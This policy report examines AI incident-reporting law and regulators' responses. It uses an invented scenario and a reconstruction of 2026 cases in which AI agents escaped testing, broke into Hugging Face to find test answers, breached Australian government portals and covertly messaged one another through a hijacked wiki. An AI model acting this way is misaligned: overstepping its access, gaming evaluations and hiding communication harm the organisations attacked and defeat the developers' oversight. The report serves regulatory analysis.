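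All three laws use the same definition, which is narrower than the EU's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that it has four categories and that three require actual harm. One, for example, covers loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an event meets these conditions before doing the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

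Most other countries require even less. The *Mapping* study looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents in twenty countries and territories outside the largest AI powers. It found 27 provisions that require or recommend a report and confirmed 78 cases where no such provision exists.

### An invented incident in three countries

Calder is an invented company in California. It sells an AI agent built on its own frontier model, has signed the Code of Practice, and has a legal representative in EU country D but no establishment in the EU. On Monday 1 March 2027, a customer asks the agent to make a program run faster. The program relies on a software component that the agent has no permission to change, so the agent guesses a password at the software host in country C and publishes its own version of the component.

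At 08:00 the new version crashes the patient records of a hospital in country B and the payments of Norda, the online bank in country A. While checking its work, the agent also copies some of Norda's customer records. The hospital and Norda notice the crashes at once, and the host discovers the intrusion at 20:00. Everyone assumes a criminal did it until the host traces the login and alerts Calder at 08:00 on Wednesday. By then the hospital has restored its records. On 10 March its doctors conclude that a postponed operation has left a patient with a lasting injury, and Calder learns of this on 12 March.

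Three EU laws apply to the victims. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its data protection authority about a breach that may put people at risk. Losing access to patient records counts as a breach, even if nobody steals them. The NIS2 directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2. Norda must notify its supervisor within four hours of classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours later and a final one within another month.

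| Latest date | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 2 March, 08:00 | Norda's first DORA notification | Bank supervisor in A |
| Tue 2 March, 08:00 | Hospital's early warning under NIS2 | Cybersecurity authority in B |
| Tue 2 March, 20:00 | Host's early warning under NIS2 | Cybersecurity authority in C |
| Thu 4 March, 08:00 | GDPR notifications from Norda and the hospital | Data protection authorities in A and B |
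| Thu 4 March | NIS2 notifications from the hospital and the host | Cybersecurity authorities in B and C |
| Fri 5 March | Norda's intermediate DORA report | Bank supervisor in A |
| Mon 8 March | Calder's report on a cybersecurity breach under the Code | AI Office |
| Mon 15 March | Calder's reports on the injury | New York and Illinois |
| Sat 27 March | Calder's reports on the injury | AI Office and California |
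| Early April | Final reports from Norda, the hospital and the host | Bank supervisor in A, cybersecurity authorities in B and C |

That makes sixteen reports to nine offices about one piece of faulty software. Calder would have two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the hospital got its records back, so Calder can use the five-day deadline instead. It owes no report under Article 73, because the high-risk category does not yet apply in March 2027. The American deadlines depend on whether the agent's actions count as a loss of control that caused the patient's injury. If the operation had gone ahead on time, Calder might not have had to report to the three states.

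Victims' deadlines start when they notice the damage, but Calder's start when it learns of its own role. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. If the host had needed three weeks to trace the login, the report to the AI Office would have been due at the end of March.

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Norda and host | What failed in their own systems | The host knows that Calder's agent was responsible | The hospital knows about the injury |
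| National authorities in A, B and C | Separate first warnings | A fuller account of the victim in their own country | Enough to see the connection, if they compare reports |
| Calder | Logs that explain everything, which nobody has read | Its agent's role, but not the harm to the patient | Its agent's role and the injury |
| AI Office | Nothing | Perhaps nothing, as no report is due yet | Calder's account of the breach |
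| American states | Nothing | Nothing | The injury, in New York and Illinois |

NIS2 and DORA require authorities to share information about incidents that affect other countries, so the cybersecurity authorities might connect the three failures before Calder does. But they would see a bad software update, not the AI agent behind it. Only Calder's logs show why the agent changed the component and whether it might do so again. Calder does not have to tell any authority about these logs until the seventh day after the crash.

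The Commission proposed a remedy for part of this in November 2025. Companies would file their reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and some other laws through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This would save victims a good deal of work, but the proposal was meant for cybersecurity and data breach reports, so Calder's report would still have reached the AI Office separately. The entry point was part of a wider package of digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the package to pass them before August 2026, and that the changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation when the AI amendments became law.

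### Who could order a stop

Calder could switch off the agent within minutes of hearing from the host. The host could also remove the altered component on Monday evening, which would protect other companies sooner than any regulator's order could. An order matters if Calder refuses or insists that a quick fix is enough.

The AI Office could require Calder to restrict or withdraw the model throughout the EU, and it could use its separate powers over AI systems against the agent. It would normally have to give Calder at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. It would probably begin with a "structured dialogue", an optional stage in which a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Before taking the agent off the market in one country, the Office would have to tell that country's authority.

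Calder built the agent on its own model, so only the Office may supervise it under the AI Act, and the market surveillance authorities in A, B and C could not ban it under the Act. They could ask the Office to act and wait up to four months for an answer. They would have much more power if a company in A had built the agent on Calder's model. A's authority could then order that company to correct a breach of the Act within 15 working days, and ban the agent in A if it did not. If neither the Commission nor another authority objected within three months, the ban would count as justified, and the other countries would have to take suitable measures too. If either objected, the Commission would have six months to decide whether the ban was justified.

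The AI Act's procedure gives the first authority to act more leeway than data protection law, under which an urgent national ban lapses after three months. Its weakness is that the authority must usually find a breach of the Act, and the Act places few duties on a general-purpose agent outside the high-risk category.

Other authorities could act faster but have narrower powers. Since Calder has no EU establishment, A's data protection authority could ban it from processing the personal data of people in A, as Italy's did with ChatGPT. That order would be based on the copied bank records and wouldn't help the hospital. The bank supervisor and the cybersecurity authorities could order Norda, the hospital or the host to disconnect from the component, but they have power only over the victims.

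US authorities are closer to Calder's engineers, but California's law gives the state a report but not the power to recall a model. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, and point out that some state laws restrict what a state can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

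### Criteria for escalating an incident

An authority that receives an incident report must decide whether to involve other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for that decision. They lead to one of three outcomes: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; or "discard".

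The first two criteria filter out events in which AI was not a cause and those the law excludes, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of remaining events escalate at once, even if nobody knows of any harm: a model helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

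The assessor checks whether each remaining incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, counts them together. The assessor then classifies the harm, rates its severity from 1 to 5, and checks whether containing the incident requires other countries and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. An incident that meets none of these criteria can still lead to an alert if it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

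Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for public health, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and finance. They kept a factor if it was relevant to the decision, had a precedent in other frameworks and was something an assessor could realistically find out. They kept nine and combined two of those into a single criterion on harm. They merged another nine into other factors and dropped the remaining nine. For example, they dropped intent because assessors rarely know it in the first hours, and because countries must report a disease outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

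They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well when many small harms added up. For example, Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, and the case escalated only because the assessors grouped the images together.

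That result is less reliable than it looks. The paper reports that neither the Grok case nor the case about psychological harm from chatbots reached severity 4 in any single category of its scale, although that is the threshold for escalation on this route. The assessors evidently judged the combined harm to be worse than the scale could show. The researchers also chose the incidents themselves and had no agreed list of correct answers to check the assessments against. The exercise is therefore good evidence about where such questions become impossible to answer, but it cannot establish a detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

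Their criticism of existing law does not depend on those results. EU and California rules mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that sees its model's weights being stolen may never learn what the thief did with them. Some harms also have no starting date. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a possible mental health crisis, according to OpenAI's figures, and no single conversation counts as the incident. The researchers suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by setting an expected level and reporting when losses rise well above it. Developers would have to agree on what to count, and each now defines such harms differently.

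In the Calder case, no authority could have answered the first question, whether AI was a cause, before Wednesday. On Wednesday, the developer's loss of control would have escalated the case immediately, five days before the Code's deadline and long before anyone knew about the injured patient. But the criteria would still have worked only if Calder told someone. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to report them.

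### One system and one culprit

The Calder case is simple in that a single agent caused all the damage. In September 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft assumes one system fails once and one company is to blame.

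Automated systems can cause harm without a single culprit. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations reacted to each other and raised prices without anyone agreeing to it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. In the spying campaign that used Claude, the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked harmless, so no single step would clearly have been reportable. A confidential channel has been proposed for reports from users, researchers and whistleblowers.

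The Act is somewhat broader than the draft guidance they criticise. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "indirectly", and a provider must report once a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. Monitoring of high-risk systems must also cover their interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and EU whistleblower protection applies. However, the Act gives only companies that build on a general-purpose model a formal right to complain about it to the AI Office, so a hospital that suspects a model of causing harm would have to go through its national authority.

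The objection is strongest when several companies each hold part of the explanation. Suppose Calder's agent published a component that was merely slow, and another company's agent at the hospital responded by deleting the records it could not load. Calder's logs would record a harmless update, and the other company's logs would record a reasonable reaction to a fault. Each company could conclude in good faith that the other had caused the incident, and the AI Office might receive no report.

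## The AI incidents of 2026 and how regulators responded

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had entered or used other organisations' systems without permission. Some of the victims had noticed nothing for months, whereas in the invented Calder case the victims notice the damage at once and one of them traces it to an AI agent two days later. Regulators had to piece together what had happened from companies, victims and the press.

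### Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company with French founders that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. The public learned whose agents they were on 21 July, when OpenAI named its own models, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

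OpenAI could have known much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first internal sighting to late May, when a team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

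OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and probably did so this quickly because Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack. OpenAI took far longer to find out where its agents had been when no victim had published an account, as in Australia.

According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. If the official was right, the AI Office heard on one of those two days, well within the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a cybersecurity breach. However, the official said only that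 the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally", which need not mean a formal report, and none of the 16 entries in OpenAI's dated timeline records a notice to a regulator.

American authorities may have heard about the incident first. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, but Forlini could not establish whether or when it did, and the FBI declined to comment.

French authorities had an interest in the incident because Hugging Face has an office in Paris. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents obtained a limited amount of private data. If this included personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority. Neither Forlini's timeline nor OpenAI's mentions a French authority, or any European cybersecurity or data protection authority. This is only weak evidence that none was involved, because authorities rarely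 announce the breach notifications they receive.

Some of the early public information was wrong. Modal Labs, another technology company, confirmed on 28 July that the agents had accessed its systems, but Hugging Face clarified the next day that they had used only an application run by one of Modal's customers. OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that it was an internal prototype the company had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The difference matters because the AI Act exempts some research, so a regulator relying on the first announcement would have been wrong about a legally important fact for a week.

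### The AI Office's questions

The Hugging Face attack took place three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so at first the Office could only talk to the companies. On 31 July senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported the next day that the Commission was also discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic.

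| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI named its models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI informs the AI Office | 0, or a day earlier |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | 12 |
| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information | 34 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and two research organisations publish theirs | 36 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting | 80 |
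| By 24 November | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more details | 126 |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing their replies | 138 |

Reports differ on when the Commission sent its formal requests. Mätzler dates the first ones to 24 August, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), the Commission had already confirmed sending requests to more than 30 AI companies, without naming them, when Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. There may have been two rounds of requests, or one round whose recipients the press learned only in October.

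Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Some of the questions to the 30 companies concerned copyright. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. A formal request puts more pressure on a company because the Commission can fine it for supplying incomplete information.

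According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are basic questions to be asking four months after the Hugging Face attack. Either the earlier replies were incomplete or the AI Office had not asked about other incidents, and the public record does not show which.

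On 9 October, the European Commission also convened the AI Office's Scientific Panel of independent experts to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control and the technical difficulty of monitoring them. Virkkunen told the panel that day about the requests, which included questions on whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic when the press described it as "investigating" them in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing a formal investigation into each company, and that they could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

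An earlier order to restrict OpenAI's main model would have added little, because the agents had left Hugging Face by 13 July and OpenAI had deactivated the model by 28 July. The delay did more harm by leaving the AI Office without a full list of incidents while OpenAI was still finding more. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Australian breach by 12 August. If the AI Office had formally asked about every incident that month and OpenAI had answered fully, the office might have learned of the breach four weeks before Australia did. It would still have needed a confidentiality agreement with Australia before sharing the confidential parts of the answer.

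### Australian government websites

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The agent reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

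Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, or 83 by the Australian calendar, since it was already 19 June there when the agent got in. But OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. The public found out two weeks after the government did.

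| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI knows, but Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The government has OpenAI's email, but the public does not know | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have found it a little earlier. That would make the first stage shorter and the second longer.

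Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, identified the breach during the first stage. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched billions of past training and evaluation runs. Hugging Face's disclosure therefore also helped Australia indirectly.

OpenAI had the most control over the second stage. It has since said that it waited until it could give the agencies the full results of its investigation, and has admitted that it should have sent them early results. In July it had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face the day after making the connection. The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious, which could justify more haste, but Hugging Face had also already disclosed it publicly, whereas nobody in Australia knew that there was anything to ask about. Publicity probably affected OpenAI's speed at least as much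 as the severity of the harm. On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page report on Hugging Face, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), while Australia had still not been told about the breach of its own systems.

The way OpenAI gave notice added to the delay. It emailed five paragraphs at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an inbox where Services Australia receives the public's reports of security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. On Monday the team began testing whether the flaw was real. It confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day.

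The news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the original email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. By then officials were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. Albanese made it public on 24 September.

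Some of those 14 days were unavoidable, since the agency had to check a claim from a stranger. It was already strengthening its security on the Monday. The delay probably did little damage, because the breach was three months old and OpenAI's review had found no sign of continuing access. But that finding came from the company whose agent had broken in, and the government had not yet checked it. If the agent had still had access, the nine days it took to tell the officials who coordinate a national response would have mattered a great deal.

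OpenAI had at least one better channel for reporting the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it for weeks, but it is less clear whether Altman had.

The government set up a taskforce, which is also considering whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). These responses came from elected politicians, who did not first have to establish that OpenAI had broken a reporting rule.

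### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which became public in late August. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways the company did not intend.

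OpenAI then sent the AI Office an incident report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before disclosing it publicly, so the researchers may have forced the company to disclose an incident it already knew about. If the report arrived only after the researchers published, the AI Office learned little from it that was not already in the press, apart from what OpenAI planned to do about the incident.

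The wiki incident did no measurable damage, and the agents stole nothing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the law required a report. The same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another recently discovered incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

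OpenAI thus reported one incident formally and left another to informal contact. The company was largely deciding for itself which incidents the AI Office would hear about in writing, so a count of formal reports would be a poor measure of how many incidents there were. This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the law leaves unclear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

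### Anthropic, Google and the elapsed times

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The Commission official said Anthropic, too, had informed the Commission before going public. In September, a similar incident involving Google's agents and three companies became public.

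The table counts days from the start of the agents' activity where the start is known.

| Case | Activity began | Developer identified it | Developer told an authority | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 11 days | 11 or 12 days | 7 days, from the victim; 12 days, from OpenAI |
| Australian government | 18 June | At most 55 days | 84 days | 98 days |
| German wiki | Spring | Unclear, but weeks before 5 September | By early September | Probably over four months |
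| Anthropic's three organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Before 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

Only the Hugging Face and Australian cases have complete figures, and these suggest that the speed of disclosure depended mainly on whether the victim noticed the incident. Hugging Face detected the attack while it was happening and disclosed it within a week. In the Australian case, nobody outside the developer noticed, and the first notice to an authority took 12 weeks.

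The Hugging Face figure also leaves out the earlier warning signs. An OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before any regulator heard about the problem. That behaviour had not yet harmed a known outside victim, so it would have been a near miss, which the AI Act does not require developers to report.

### Did the AI Act apply?

Lawyers disagree about whether these incidents triggered duties under the AI Act, partly because the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to one of four kinds of harm, and a break-in alone is not one of them. The best arguments for counting the Hugging Face incident would be that the agents' access to private data breached rules protecting fundamental rights, which include data protection, or that the damage amounted to serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The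 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the law might not cover future ones.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill much of the gap, because both treat a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has promised to report more than the Act clearly requires. But neither document can add to the Act's list of harms. If the Commission fined OpenAI under the Act for a missing report and OpenAI challenged the fine, a court would have to decide whether the incident fits the Act's own definition. It is harder to argue that any of these texts covers the wiki, because it involved neither theft nor demonstrated harm.

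The Australian case raises the question of whether developers must report incidents that happen outside the EU. The Act's definition does not say that the harm must happen in the EU, and the duty to report to the AI Office covers serious incidents in general. A developer could still argue that a breach of an Australian server does not concern a European regulator. The Commission's questions about where the EU was affected suggest that it considers location important, although it could have asked for reasons unrelated to the definition.

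The larger dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incident happened during tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a prototype it never intended to release. On a strict reading of the exemption, the Act did not apply to that prototype, regardless of how much damage it did.

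There are three answers to this. The weakest is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were certainly acting in the real world. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that description.

OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the attack, copying private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Forlini reported on 29 July that OpenAI had released the model that month. The exemption could therefore protect the model's part in the attack only if it was not yet on the market between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had also lowered the model's safeguards for the test, so it could argue that the tested version differed from the one customers used.

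People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission seems to prefer this argument, which does not depend on the reporting duty. The Act supports this reading because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic already have these duties because both sell such models in the EU. The remaining difficulty is that the prototype was not one of those models.

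The disagreement is therefore about whether the duty applies to each released model or to the company as a whole. Under the first reading, a developer can run its riskiest experiments on unreleased models without the AI Office having any say. Under the second, the AI Office can examine all of a developer's testing, but only if the developer has something on the EU market. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, because an escaped prototype can do as much harm as a released model. But legislators wrote the exemption to protect research, and a court may hesitate to read it narrowly when a large fine depends on it.

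OpenAI could also object that the attack took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, so OpenAI could use this objection to contest a fine but not to deny a breach. The objection would be weaker for anything OpenAI failed to report after 2 August, including incidents that its review uncovered later that month.

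The law was no clearer in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. The category for models that deceive their developers might apply, because OpenAI's agents had evaded controls for weeks, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether they risked a catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", but no rule in the EU or California clearly required the company to report it.

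### Duty, goodwill, victims and the press

Little of what regulators learned in the first weeks came from disclosures required by law. The only formal report the Commission is known to have received under the AI Act concerned the wiki incident, which caused the least damage and may not have required a report. Legal obligations mattered more later, when the AI Office could demand answers and threaten fines. Even then, it asked about incidents it already knew of or asked developers how many others there had been.

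OpenAI had reasons other than goodwill to notify the AI Office early about the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident, the FBI may have been involved, and the AI Office would soon gain the power to impose fines. Without that pressure, OpenAI was much slower, taking at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed and that it could have kept quiet. It deserves some credit for searching its past runs at all, since a developer that does not search has nothing to report. For the same reason, OpenAI's longer list of known incidents does not show that its agents are more dangerous than its competitors'.

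Victims and outsiders brought much of the rest to light. Hugging Face detected its own attacker and published within days. Researchers exposed the wiki, and journalists established that OpenAI's leadership had known about it. In Australia, a senator's request led the government to release the documents that show how slowly the warning moved through its offices. But victims and outsiders can report only activity they can see, and if a government portal leaks data unnoticed, journalists have nothing to find. This record omits undiscovered incidents, so no one can know the real share that came to light through luck or outside pressure.

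The independent technical review also depended on the company's consent. On 29 July, 26 days before the AI Office made its first formal requests, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, were assessing its models' behaviour. They published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The arrangement let outsiders study the incident before the regulator had demanded anything, but OpenAI controlled the terms of access, and the AI Office could not be sure of getting the same material.

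### What regulators told one another

There is no public record of one regulator warning another in any of these cases. The AI Office learned about Hugging Face from OpenAI and about Anthropic's incident from Anthropic. Australia heard from OpenAI, although the Commission had been in contact with the company since July. The AI Office may not have known about the Australian breach before September, in which case it could not have warned Australia about it. But it knew by late July that OpenAI's agents had entered other services. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI said it would notify the owners directly, which left the company to decide who was affected and when they heard.

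The AI Board, which brings together national representatives, met on 18 November. Uuk's summary of the meeting lists autonomous vehicles, AI literacy, market surveillance and a general review of technical developments, but no separate discussion of the incidents. Two days earlier, the AI Office's review for the Advisory Forum, a body of companies and civil society groups, did cover incidents. National authorities may have discussed the incidents in private, but the Board does not meet again until early March, so it is badly suited to responding to an attack that lasts four days.

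In banking models, the home supervisor knows more than the others and has reason to keep quiet. In the 2026 incidents, the developer was in that position. No American regulator had both the logs and a duty to share them, so the AI Office and Australia had no home authority to ask. Authorities in different countries each dealt separately with the same company, which could tell one of them within a day and another after a month. These authorities did not have the problem that delayed Danske Bank's supervisors, each of whom could regard the branch as the other's job.

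Virkkunen has pointed out that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to recur, and the Commission has raised the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Australia's experience suggests that a warning from abroad would also have to reach the right office. Within Australia, OpenAI's email took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the officials in charge of national cyber security.

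## Proposals for coordinating AI incident response

During the incidents of 2026, regulators relied on developers to tell them what had happened, and apparently no regulator warned another. Since then, some governments and researchers have proposed a new international body, while others have proposed a direct line between two governments, promises from companies or stricter reporting laws.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

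The idea for this board came partly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum at the G7 summit in June 2026 where countries could agree on common standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited by Hemmadi (2026). Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) objected that the companies wanted to share oversight with governments, and urged the G7 to accept the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

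By September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was calling the proposed organization a "technology stability board" and said it would take on the more ambitious task of evaluating models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised the plan with G20 countries on 18 September and with his G7 counterparts four days later. He did not say publicly who would sit on the board, whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen to a model that failed.

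It is also unclear how hard Canada is pushing. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety work (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December he said governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Uuk notes that three European campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have asked EU leaders to back the board.

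### What the Financial Stability Board can do

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The FSB monitors risks, coordinates the work of standard-setters and checks whether members have adopted what they agreed to. Members decide by consensus, and the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. A country that ignores a standard faces a critical report and pressure from other members, but the FSB cannot fine it or order it to comply.

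The FSB's record is mixed. In 2021 it reviewed the reforms it had promoted for banks that are "too big to fail" and concluded that these banks had become more resilient and easier to wind up, although obstacles remained. The review cannot show how much would have happened without the FSB, because the FSB was judging its own work and national parliaments had passed the laws. Members have also missed deadlines, including the United States, the EU and Britain, which all missed the January 2023 deadline for the final part of the Basel III rules on bank capital, whose adoption the FSB tracks.

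The crisis management group for Credit Suisse followed a standard set by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The group's foreign members knew the bank well but had no vote on what would happen to it. In February 2024, almost a year after the bank collapsed, the FSB published a peer review of Switzerland's rules for such banks and recommended stronger powers for the Swiss regulator. A similar board for AI might prepare regulators for an incident and criticise them afterwards, but the developer's home country would still make the decisions during the incident.

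The comparison is also inexact, because the FSB does not clear a bank's products before the bank sells them. Canada's proposed board would act more like a medicines regulator. With only the FSB's powers, the board could publish a warning about a model, but a national authority would have to stop the release. Its members would probably be national officials too, and the vote on Danske Bank's supervisors suggests that such officials are reluctant to censure one another.

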